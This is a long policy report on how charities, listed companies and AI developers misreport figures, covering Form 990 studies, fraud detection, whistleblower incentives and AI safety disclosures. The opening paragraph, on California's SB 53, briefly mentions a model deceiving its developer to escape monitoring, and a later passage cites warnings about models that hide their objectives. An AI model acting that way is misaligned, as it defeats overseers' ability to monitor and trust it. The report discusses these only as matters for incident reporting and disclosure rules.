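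The duty to report incidents also has gaps. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Based on the public account, the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 probably fell outside the definition. Developers report qualifying incidents to the state's emergency office, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

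## How often nonprofits misreport on Form 990

Charities that split their costs between mission and overheads have much the same problem as AI developers that split their compute between safety and everything else. Researchers have spent more than twenty years checking how charities make this split, and have found that charities often get it wrong.

### Why charities want a high program ratio

A charity that spends $8 million on programs, $1.5 million on management and $500,000 on fundraising has a program ratio, the share of spending that goes to programs, of 80%. If it relabels $500,000 of managers' salaries as program spending without changing the managers' work, the ratio rises to 85%.

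Charities benefit from those five points. Charity Navigator, a rating agency, gives most charities more credit as the ratio rises, up to 85%, according to *Identical ratios* (Ling and Roberts, 2024). Its competitor CharityWatch requires at least 75% for an A-minus and over 90% for an A-plus. Executives' pay also tends to rise with the ratio, and federal agencies limit how much of a grant can be spent on administration.

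Some funders act on the overhead ratio even when it is misleading. In one case from a five-year project on overhead costs, a funder told a charity that it wouldn't renew a grant because the charity's Form 990 showed overheads above 30% of spending (Wing, Pollak and colleagues, 2006, *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*). The charity's financial statements showed 12%, because they included donated space and services, which the form leaves out. How much ordinary donors react to ratings is less clear, but a manager who has nearly lost a grant this way has good reason to watch the ratio.

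### Zeros that are hard to believe

The overhead cost project analysed more than 250,000 returns, surveyed about 1,500 nonprofits and studied nine in depth. It found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported spending nothing on fundraising. Those returns were for 2000, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. Reporting zero was less common among larger organisations, but a quarter of those with $1 million to $5 million in contributions did so, as did nearly a fifth of those with more than $5 million.

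Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, tried to exclude nonprofits that really had no fundraising costs by dropping any with less than $100,000 in donations. Of the rest, 46% reported no fundraising costs. Yetman and Yetman think almost none of these reports can be right, because even the cost of sending donors receipts counts as fundraising. Nonprofit Quarterly reported a later count by the Scripps Howard News Service, which found that 41% of nonprofits with budgets of at least $1 million reported no fundraising costs, though that group includes organisations that may not ask for donations at all.

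An implausible zero can be correct under the form's rules if a related organisation paid for the fundraising, and a positive figure may be too low. The share of returns that are wrong could therefore be lower or higher than the 37% that look suspicious. Suppose 370 of 1,000 charities report an implausible zero and a third of them have a good explanation. That leaves 247 wrong returns, or 25%. If a fifth of the other 630 charities reported a positive figure that was too low, that adds 126 wrong returns and brings the total back to 37%.

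For two of their nine case studies, the project's researchers deliberately chose charities that had reported zero fundraising costs. Both figures were wrong. One charity had a part-time employee whose only job was fundraising. The other's audited accounts showed more than $500,000 of fundraising costs, but a tax specialist at the firm that audited them entered zero on the Form 990. When the researchers asked about it almost a year later, nobody at the charity had noticed.

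### Comparing returns with a second record

Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, examined whether charities that reported zero fundraising costs had really spent nothing. They checked the charities' websites for signs of fundraising and obtained audited accounts for some of them. Michelle Yetman said in an interview with Byrne (2024), in *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*, that the accounts often showed fundraising costs missing from the return. Such a discrepancy is much stronger evidence of misreporting than a donation page on a website. Krishnan and colleagues concluded that improper reporting explained at least some of the zeros.

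Telemarketing offers a better test, because a charity that hires a telemarketer has certainly paid for fundraising. Many states make professional fundraisers report how much each campaign raised and how much of it they kept. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) matched such reports from eight states with 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 nonprofits.

The paper gives an example of how a charity can hide the cost of fundraising. The charity spends $60,000 on programs, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. It then hires a telemarketer, who raises $25,000, keeps $18,750 and gives the charity the remaining $6,250, which it spends on programs. The rules require the charity to report all $25,000 as revenue and the telemarketer's $18,750 as a fundraising expense.

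| How the charity reports the campaign | Program ratio |
|---|---|
| Full revenue and full fee, as the rules require | 58% |
| Full revenue, but half the fee relabelled as program spending | 66% |
| Only the $6,250 it received | 69% |

Keating and colleagues classified a return as hiding the cost altogether if it showed no fundraising expense, or if its total contributions were smaller than the telemarketers' receipts. They found this in 27% of returns. In another 9%, the fundraising expense was smaller than the telemarketers' fees, so the charity had apparently reported some of the fees elsewhere. Some of these returns may have been legal, since charities can sometimes split the cost of a campaign that also serves their mission.

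Some of the mismatches could have arisen because a campaign started in one financial year and ended in the next. To rule this out, Keating and colleagues compared one year of campaigns with the total of three years of returns. Even then, 14% of the sample seemed to misreport revenue and 4% seemed to move costs. A charity fails that test only if its figures are far off, so 18% is close to a minimum. Other researchers cite the version published in 2008 for a much higher rate, 74% of filings.

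Prentice (2018), in *Misreporting Nonprofit Lobbying Engagement and Expenses*, used the same approach for lobbying. A charity can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much, so it may want to report little lobbying to the IRS. North Carolina sets no such limit but makes organisations and their lobbyists file expense reports every quarter. Prentice compared the IRS and state reports for 143 charities in fiscal 2011.

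Each charity's federal figure should have been at least as large as its state figure. The IRS asks about lobbying anywhere, while North Carolina asks only about lobbying in the state and exempts some messages to members and small campaigns aimed at the public. Yet 63 of the charities, or 44%, reported more lobbying to the state than to the IRS, and 38 of those reported none to the IRS. Together, the 63 charities left about $1.37 million off their federal returns. The true rate of underreporting is probably higher, because a charity that lobbied in several states could omit its North Carolina spending and still report a larger total to the IRS.

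Larger charities did better in both comparisons, but both tests are easier for a large organisation to pass, so the results are less reassuring about large AI companies than they seem. A charity with $50 million in other donations could leave out the whole cost of a $1 million telemarketing campaign, and its contributions would still exceed the telemarketer's receipts. Keating and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed misreporting by large charities for this reason.

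### Mistakes and manipulation

Many charities don't know how they spend their money. In the overhead project's survey, barely a third tracked in each pay period how staff divided their time between programs, management and fundraising. In most of the nine case-study organisations, one or two people decided at the end of the year how everyone had spent their time. Only a quarter of the nonprofits that received foundation grants correctly counted the cost of writing the proposals as fundraising.

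Some errors make the charity look worse, so they are unlikely to be attempts to impress donors. Since 2008, Form 990 has had a box for charities that have discovered a significant theft or misuse of their assets. Yetman told Byrne that about 5% of the charities in one sample had ticked it for something else, such as selling a building.

Keating and colleagues also lean towards ignorance as the explanation. Small charities without audits were the most likely to leave out telemarketing costs. Charities whose telemarketers kept an especially large share of the money they raised were no more likely than others to do so, as they should have been if embarrassment were the main motive.

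But the errors look systematic. Hager, Pollak and colleagues (2004), in *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits*, report that nearly all the cost-classification errors in the nine case studies understated overheads. Krishnan and colleagues found that charities were more likely to misreport when their donations or managers' pay depended more on the reported figures.

Ignorance and incentives can combine to make nonprofits understate their overheads. A manager will investigate an overhead figure that looks too high, and may well find a mistake, but has no reason to check one that looks pleasingly low. Hager and colleagues describe one agency that planned to change its allocation method because its overheads looked higher than those of similar organisations. The new method was bound to produce a lower figure without anyone having to lie.

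Chan and Zhang studied deliberate misreporting in an online experiment, described in UT Austin News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance*. Participants playing nonprofit managers were privately told their true program ratio, then chose what ratio to report to other participants who were deciding where to donate. Among managers who cared about the mission, those who had accepted lower pay were much more likely to inflate the ratio. Chan and Zhang think the sacrifice gave them a sense of moral licence. Fines on the organisation deterred cheating better at low-paying nonprofits, while fines on the manager worked better at high-paying ones. Because the jobs were hypothetical, the experiment can't show how often real managers cheat, but it suggests that a manager's belief in the cause is not a good reason to trust the figures they report.

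Ling and Roberts looked for manipulation in 17,451 annual Form 990s from 4,063 mostly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, all with spending changes of at least 5%. They argue that when a charity's spending changes a lot, its program ratio (the share of spending that goes to programs) should change too. For example, if a charity with $80 of program spending and $20 of fixed overheads spends another $10 on programs, its ratio rises from 80% to 82%. In 23% of the returns, the ratio stayed practically the same. This happened more often where donations and executives' pay were more sensitive to the ratio.

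The 23% can include honest charities, so it is not a rate of manipulation. Ling and Roberts count a ratio as identical if it changes by less than 0.5%, which can easily happen without manipulation. Suppose a charity with an 80% ratio increases its spending by 9%, about the median change in the sample, and puts 84% of the new money into programs. Its ratio rises only to 80.3%. A charity might also use the same allocation percentages every year out of habit rather than dishonesty.

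Identical ratios are more suspicious when a nonprofit reports them repeatedly. The link with pay and donations held for nonprofits that did so several times, but not for those that did so only once. A total of 454 nonprofits reported identical ratios in three or more years, and 37 never reported a change.

### Costs that a related organisation pays

Charities often consist of several legal entities, each filing its own return. If one entity raises the money and another runs the programs, the second can truthfully report no fundraising costs. Five of the six larger organisations in the overhead project's case studies were structured this way, and three of those five put all or nearly all their overheads in one entity.

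*Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) compared charities that received support from related organisations with charities that did not. The supported charities were more likely to report no administrative costs, and to report fundraising costs that were zero or too low. This weakens the older studies that treated a zero as a sign of bad reporting, but it doesn't make the figures more useful to donors, who still see a charity that appears to cost nothing to run.

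OpenAI's nonprofit could have the same problem. Its return for 2023 shows a program ratio of 93%, with only about $191,000 spent outside programs. Suppose the operating companies' lawyers and accountants had also done $500,000 of work for the nonprofit for free. The return would look the same, because the form leaves out donated services, but the ratio with that work included would be 79%. There is no evidence that this happened, and it would have been legal, but the ratio is too easy to change when a nonprofit has a much larger affiliated company.

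The same could happen on a much larger scale now that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion. If the foundation gave away $1 billion in a year and spent $50 million on the staff who chose the grants, its ratio would be 95%. If OpenAI's commercial company employed those staff instead, the foundation could report close to 100%.

A nonprofit's Form 990 can also leave out costs that related organisations pay, as with the models and safety research that OpenAI's nonprofit listed as accomplishments in 2023. A filer must report what related organisations pay its officers, but not what else they spend.

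Wing and colleagues want the IRS to require consolidated returns, which would combine all entities under common control, as ordinary accounting rules already require. For most charities this would be a technical change, but for OpenAI such a rule could have put the whole group's costs on the public record years ago, without an IPO or any change to securities law. The extra work would have been small, since the group already had consolidated accounts for 2023.

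### How often the IRS examines returns

The IRS examined 666 returns in the Form 990 series in fiscal 2024, down from 1,020 a year earlier, according to IRS data book figures reported by MinistryWatch. Prentice says roughly 500,000 charities file Form 990 each year. That gives an examination rate of about 0.13%, but the real rate is lower because the 666 returns include the shorter forms that small organisations file.

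IRS examinations had been falling for years. Based on the year-on-year changes in Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), examinations of Form 990 and its shorter versions halved between fiscal 2016 and 2019. In fiscal 2025, examinations in a broader group that also includes pension plans and government entities rose by about 13%, which the law firm attributes to the administration's publicly announced objectives. Penalties also rose, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*. Even if the IRS had tripled its examinations of Form 990 from the 2024 level, it would have examined only about 0.4% of returns.

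This neglect is understandable, because the IRS exists mainly to collect tax, and reporting a salary under programs instead of management doesn't usually change what a charity owes. The division that examines charities also oversees organisations with more than $60 trillion in assets, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA).

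Penalties for a bad return are small for a large organisation. A nonprofit with more than $1 million in receipts can owe $100 a day, up to $50,000, for a late, incomplete or incorrect return, and inflation adjustments raise these statutory amounts somewhat. A nonprofit that fails to file for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption. An officer who wilfully signs a false return commits a felony, but prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew it was false, which is hard when the charity's time records are as poor as most of those in the overhead project.

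One charity that Prentice followed reported no lobbying to the IRS from 2004 to 2014, but North Carolina's public records show that it spent more than $550,000 on lobbying in the last five of those years. The IRS could have found the discrepancy on the state's website.

### Which findings apply to AI companies

The 18% and 36% rates from the telemarketing study don't apply to companies like Anthropic and Alphabet. The charities that hid telemarketing costs altogether had median assets of $255,000, and 29% of them had no audit. A frontier developer has a large finance department and an outside auditor who tests its total expenses against invoices, so it is very unlikely to omit its biggest supplier because of a tax preparer's data-entry error. There are also few frontier developers, and even a good average for thousands of charities would reveal little about any one developer.

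The problems with dividing shared costs do apply to AI developers. The nonprofits Ling and Roberts studied spent $108 million a year on average, so size doesn't remove the temptation to manage a ratio. Having an auditor doesn't remove it either. Wing and colleagues found that auditors didn't consider a charity's method of allocating costs an important audit issue, although donors cared about little else. The share of spending that a developer reports as safety would probably get even less attention, because it wouldn't be part of the audited accounts.

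Audits can also miss outright fraud. Yetman and Yetman describe a charity that collected more than $100 million a year to pass on to other charities. It wrote cheques to them, recorded the payments in its books, and then voided the cheques and kept the money. Its auditor approved the accounts every year. The authorities found out from two former employees whom the charity had fired for questioning its accounting.

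Researchers could prove misreporting only when they had a second record to compare with the return. The most useful records came from third parties, such as telemarketers who had to file under a different law and gained nothing by protecting the charity's ratio. Outsiders can already make a similar comparison for an AI developer's total compute spending, because suppliers such as SpaceX disclose some of their contracts. Congress could make this much easier by requiring cloud companies to report how much compute they sell to each frontier developer, as states require telemarketers to report each campaign.

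That wouldn't reveal how much of the compute went to safety, because the cloud company doesn't know either. If a developer publishes its safety share anyway, experience with charities suggests that any error will probably overstate it, so readers should treat the number as a maximum.

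## How often listed companies misreport, and who catches them

Listed companies have more reason than charities to get their accounts right, because outside firms audit the accounts, executives certify them, and investors can sue. Many companies misreport anyway, but estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to over 40%, largely because researchers count different things.

A misstatement is a figure that breaks the accounting rules, whether by accident or on purpose. Fraud is a material falsehood told with intent to deceive, and it need not involve the accounts. An audit deficiency occurs when the auditor signs an opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be right.

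### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

Researchers can count only the frauds that come to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001. Andersen's other clients immediately came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who didn't want to inherit a hidden fraud. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also searched for similar frauds.

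Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that the two groups had misbehaved equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed everything at Andersen's former clients. If so, the chance of getting caught in normal times is:

detection probability = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

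Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two in three cases stay hidden. The true rate then follows from the detected one:

true rate = detected rate ÷ detection probability

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332 gives 10.2%. The table applies the same calculation to the other measures.

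| Measure | Caught, % of large companies | Estimated total, % |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatements, excluding clerical errors | 13.5 | 41 |
| Alleged securities fraud | 3.4 | 10 |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 2.6 | 8 |
| Alleged fraud exposed through an auditor | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Dyck and colleagues call these totals lower bounds because even intense scrutiny probably missed some fraud. If it exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the estimated detection probability would fall to 0.27 and the estimated rate of securities fraud would rise to almost 13%.

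But the estimate could also be too high. A new auditor might have insisted on correcting a judgement call that Andersen had made reasonably, which would make Andersen's clients look worse than they were. Dyck and colleagues compared those clients with other companies on eight measures of misconduct, and the clients looked no worse before the scandal. In 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, there was again no significant difference. A bigger weakness is that the 0.33 detection probability comes from accounting problems, which new auditors are good at finding, while securities fraud also includes offences such as hiding a price-fixing scheme. The detection probability for securities fraud alone was 0.47, which gives a rate of 7%.

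These are also allegations, since companies almost always settle such lawsuits before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. The 41% is even further from a fraud rate because it includes many minor errors. Most of the data also predate the full effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made executives certify their accounts and tightened the rules for auditors, so the 10% can't be applied directly to Alphabet or Anthropic in 2026. The detection probability is more useful because it implies that most misconduct never comes out, which makes a clean record weak evidence of honesty.

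### Legal distortion, restatements and weak audits

Managers can also mislead investors without breaking any rule. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2015), in *The Misrepresentation of Earnings*, asked 375 senior finance executives what share of companies use the discretion in accounting rules to misrepresent their performance in a given year. Those at listed companies estimated about 20%, and thought a typical distortion was about 10 cents per dollar of profit. They also believed a third of the companies doing this understate their profits, for example to save some for a worse year.

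One finance chief described a company that could have reported earnings anywhere from $1.45 to $1.55 a share, and whose managers discussed which number they wanted. AI developers that own their chips have at least as much room to adjust their reported earnings when they estimate how long the chips will last.

The survey's questions were about companies in general and excluded fraud, so the 20% is the respondents' opinion of other people's behaviour, though few people are better placed to judge. Adding it to the 10% would probably count some companies twice.

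A company that finds a material error in its published accounts has to issue a correction, called a restatement. US companies made more than 1,700 restatements in 2006 but only a few hundred in 2020. The number jumped in 2021, when SEC staff questioned how hundreds of shell companies had accounted for one kind of security. The long decline before that could mean that companies were making fewer errors or that they were finding fewer of them.

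Audit deficiencies have fallen even faster. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects a sample of listed companies' audits. At the four largest accounting firms, its inspectors found that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion in 26% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024.

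These percentages are rates of deficient audits, not of false accounts. The PCAOB (2026), which found 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected deficient, warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the average inspected one.

The accounting profession and its critics disagree about why the rate fell. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a group that represents audit firms, credits "meaningful progress" by the firms. A writer on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suspects that the inspectors have become more lenient. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate for the four largest firms would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The writer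 concedes that the evidence for leniency is circumstantial, and the inspection process is confidential. But the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement and none explaining this one, so the 8% deserves some scepticism.

### Who exposes fraud

People whose job is to catch fraud expose only a small share of the frauds that come to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each. In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a crisis or a change of management. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

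| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases, % |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1 |
| Short sellers | 14.5 |
| Financial analysts | 13.8 |
| Media | 13.2 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2 |
| Auditors | 10.5 |
| SEC | 6.6 |
| Customers and competitors | 4.6 |
| Shareholders | 3.3 |
| Law firms | 3.3 |

The figure for short sellers is the least certain. They rarely identify themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against the company had been unusually high just before the fraud came out. Journalists caught a larger share of the big frauds. If each fraud is weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, with the largest amounts capped, the media's share rises to 24%.

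Employees did well at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their work, while outsiders have to search for it. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Auditors also had a reason to stay quiet, since half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose clients' frauds were exposed by someone else.

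Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such claims are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the sample contains only 26 cases exposed by employees. But the gap persisted when Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and for how hierarchical the companies were, and health care didn't attract more frivolous lawsuits.

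Legal protection against dismissal had no visible effect on whistleblowing by employees. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened it, employees' share of detections fell from 18% to 13%. However, the period after the law was short, and auditors were exposing more frauds by then, which reduced everyone else's share. Protection might fail because it can save a whistleblower's current job but can't stop colleagues from turning hostile or other employers from refusing to hire them.

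### What this implies for AI companies

Employees matter even more for checking AI developers' safety claims than for catching ordinary fraud, because only they can see which jobs on a chip cluster were really safety work.

Since 2010 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The program also covers lies told to investors in private companies, so employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can use it. California's SB 53 protects AI whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, also relies on remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. Evidence from the earlier frauds suggests that legislators who want employees to come forward should consider paying them.

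Rewards matter more when employees own shares, because exposing a fraud lowers the value of their stock. In the 2009 study, share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation. With a fall of that size, an AI researcher with $5 million of stock would lose $1 million, not counting any losses from retaliation. If the SEC collected a $20 million penalty, a reward of $2 million to $6 million would more than cover the loss. But a researcher who revealed that the company had quietly denied its safety team resources would get no reward unless the company had also deceived investors about it.

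Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A rule that voids such agreements would cost the government nothing and might do more to help employees speak up than another promise of job protection.

### What companies tell investors about AI

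Most of what listed companies file about AI is neither fraud nor misstatement. It is good news or generic warnings. Strauss and colleagues based their finding about overwhelmingly positive 8-Ks on filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They had a small language model sort the 7,440 filings with enough text by tone:

- 4,952 were positive (67%).
- 1,367 were negative (18%).
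- 1,121 were neutral (15%).

The model sorted filings into only three categories, so the data don't show how positive any filing was. The study also has no comparison group. Companies use 8-Ks to announce contracts and results on every subject, and perhaps two-thirds of all such notices are positive.

Nearly all the filings concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and cloud contracts, and safety rarely came up. Companies filed most of them under an optional item for other events. The biggest companies filed very few, presumably because a single event is rarely material to a company of that size. In almost three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

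Companies increasingly mention AI risks in their annual reports, but give little detail. Strauss and colleagues cite a count by the software company Arize AI, which found that 56% of the 500 largest US companies listed AI as a risk factor in their latest annual reports in 2024. They also cite a study of 10-Ks by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), who found mostly stock phrases that would fit almost any company. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies to ask for specifics.

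Similar gaps appear outside securities filings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the annual reports, websites and other public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000.

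Companies that did acknowledge AI risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or competition between companies at the expense of safety, though a panel of 272 experts had ranked both among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

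Few large listed companies are such developers, so 15% may represent only two or three companies. Saeri and colleagues chose their sample in December 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all unlisted. Anthropic's prospectus, with its warnings about models that hide their objectives, would have improved the result. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it, so an omission doesn't prove neglect.

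### How a filing can be true and useless

A warning can be true and still give readers no information. Suppose one in five AI developers has had a serious safety incident that it hasn't disclosed, and 90% of developers warn that their models "could cause harm", whether or not they have had such an incident. A reader who sees the warning should still think there is a 20% chance that the developer has had one.

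Now suppose that 90% of the developers with an incident print the warning, but only 10% of the others do. If 20 out of 100 developers have had an incident, 18 of them print the warning, and so do 8 of the other 80. A developer that prints the warning then has an 18 in 26 chance, or 69%, of having had an incident. The wording is the same in both cases, so it is informative only if companies with nothing to report leave it out.

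Warnings help protect companies from lawsuits, so even those companies tend to include them. A regulator can fix this by asking for information that differs between companies, such as the number of incidents above a defined severity.

Selective disclosure can mislead readers more than boilerplate does. A developer could truthfully announce that its new model passed 19 safety tests and omit that it failed a twentieth. Investors could sue over this half-truth if the omitted test was material, but they would first have to learn about the test.

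### AI-washing

AI-washing means exaggerating how much a product or business uses AI, or what its AI can do. The SEC and federal prosecutors have pursued several cases, and three show how such claims are exposed.

Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, claimed in SEC filings and marketing between 2019 and 2023 that it used its clients' personal data in machine-learning models to choose investments. When SEC examiners questioned the firm in 2021, it admitted that it had never used the data or built the algorithm, but it kept making similar claims. It paid a $225,000 penalty in March 2024.

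**Presto Automation**, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but workers abroad had to help with most orders. It also hid that another company supplied the speech technology in the early version. Presto disclosed an SEC inquiry in 2023 and admitted in later filings how much the system relied on people. The SEC issued an order against the company in January 2025 but imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

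Nate, a private start-up, raised more than $42 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. Journalists at The Information reported in 2022 that people were doing much of the work. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, alleging that the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

No investor in these cases discovered the lie just by reading a filing. Filings still helped with Delphia and Presto, because they gave the SEC a dated, written claim to compare with the facts. The Nate case shows that the ban on lying to investors also applies to companies that file no accounts, although those companies make fewer official statements to test.

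The lies were also crude. A frontier developer has real AI, so it is more likely to exaggerate something hard to define, such as its safety spending or how soon a data centre will be ready. Recent private lawsuits involve claims closer to these. In January 2026 shareholders sued the cloud company CoreWeave, alleging that it had concealed construction delays and overstated its ability to meet demand. The same month, bondholders sued Oracle, alleging that it had sold them debt without revealing how much more it would need to borrow for AI data centres. These are only allegations, but they concern the kind of claim about compute that outsiders find hardest to check.

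The SEC created a unit in February 2025 whose remit includes fraud involving AI, but lawsuits by private investors may be a stronger check on newly listed developers. People who bought shares under Anthropic's prospectus can sue over a material falsehood within one year of discovering it, but no later than three years after the offering. Anyone who leaks or uncovers a false figure before late 2029 could therefore prompt a lawsuit.

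### Which statements carry liability

A company's risk from making a false statement depends on the kind of statement. Figures for past revenue and spending are the riskiest to get wrong, because someone can check them against invoices and bank records. In a prospectus, even an honest mistake creates liability if it is material.

But some audited figures, such as the useful life of a chip, are estimates, and courts often treat estimates as opinions. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an honest opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong. An investor has to show that the company didn't believe the opinion, that the opinion contained a false fact, or that the company misled investors by leaving something out. A developer that sincerely assumed its chips would last six years would be safe unless it concealed a study in which its own engineers estimated three.

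Forecasts get more protection. A 1995 law shields a reporting company from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew it was false. The shield doesn't cover accounts prepared under US accounting rules, initial public offerings or cases brought by the SEC. Anthropic therefore couldn't use it for its prospectus forecast that it would spend $125–150 billion on Google's chips, though courts give some protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings. Anthropic can use the shield for forecasts in its 10-K, but OpenAI can't use it until it becomes a reporting company.

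Aspirations such as "we are committed to safety" carry the least risk. Courts usually call them puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A company can lose this protection by attaching facts to the slogan. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety was its priority and cited a low accident rate as evidence. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the rate was false. A judge let the case proceed, and the company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million.

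After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although its own safety review had already identified a problem with the flight-control software. Boeing paid the SEC $200 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

These rules reward vagueness. If the invented developer says it spends a fifth of its compute on safety, that is a factual statement, and the developer could be liable if the true share is 12%. If it says it "invests significantly in safety", it would almost certainly not be liable at 12%, and probably not at 2%. A careful lawyer would recommend the second wording, so the threat of lawsuits alone is unlikely to produce a useful figure. A rule requiring every developer to publish the percentage would remove the option of being vague.

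## Who reads the filings

Someone has to read a filing before anyone can sue over its errors or act on its contents. OpenAI's charity returns are a good test of whether outsiders read filings, because OpenAI is famous and anyone can compare its returns from year to year.

### How readers noticed that "safely" had gone

A charity describes its mission on the first page of Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares, year by year, the six versions OpenAI used between 2016 and 2024.

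| Returns for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | It aims to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI, and share its plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing its plans |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Will build general-purpose AI itself, and deploy "safe AI technology" |
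| 2022 and 2023 | Adds that this AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything to one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

The last version mentions neither safety nor freedom from financial pressure. Sam Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, and two readers drew attention to it in February 2026.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, copied the mission statements from Nonprofit Explorer, a free database run by the news organisation ProPublica. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help load them into software that tracks edits, so that each change stood out. Willison published the result on 13 February 2026, 88 days after Altman signed.

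Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change while reviewing the new return, and marked up copies of it and the previous one. He wrote about it in *OpenAI Quietly Removes "Safely" From Its Mission* (Ebrahim, 2026) for The Conversation, whose articles other outlets may republish for free. An Indian news site republished the piece on 16 February, and an insurance trade magazine did so a day later. Ebrahim mentions that "highly specialized outlets" had already covered the change, so he may not have been the first to notice it.

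OpenAI cut its mission statement to a single sentence, and the change went largely unnoticed for three months, which is a long time for one of the world's best-known companies. But OpenAI signed the return 321 days after the end of the year it covered, so most of the delay came from the filing deadline, not from slow readers.

The press then spread the story without checking it carefully. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote in Fortune that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. The versions printed in the article show "safely" only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although "safe" had been there from the start. The count in the title is also wrong, because six versions make five changes.

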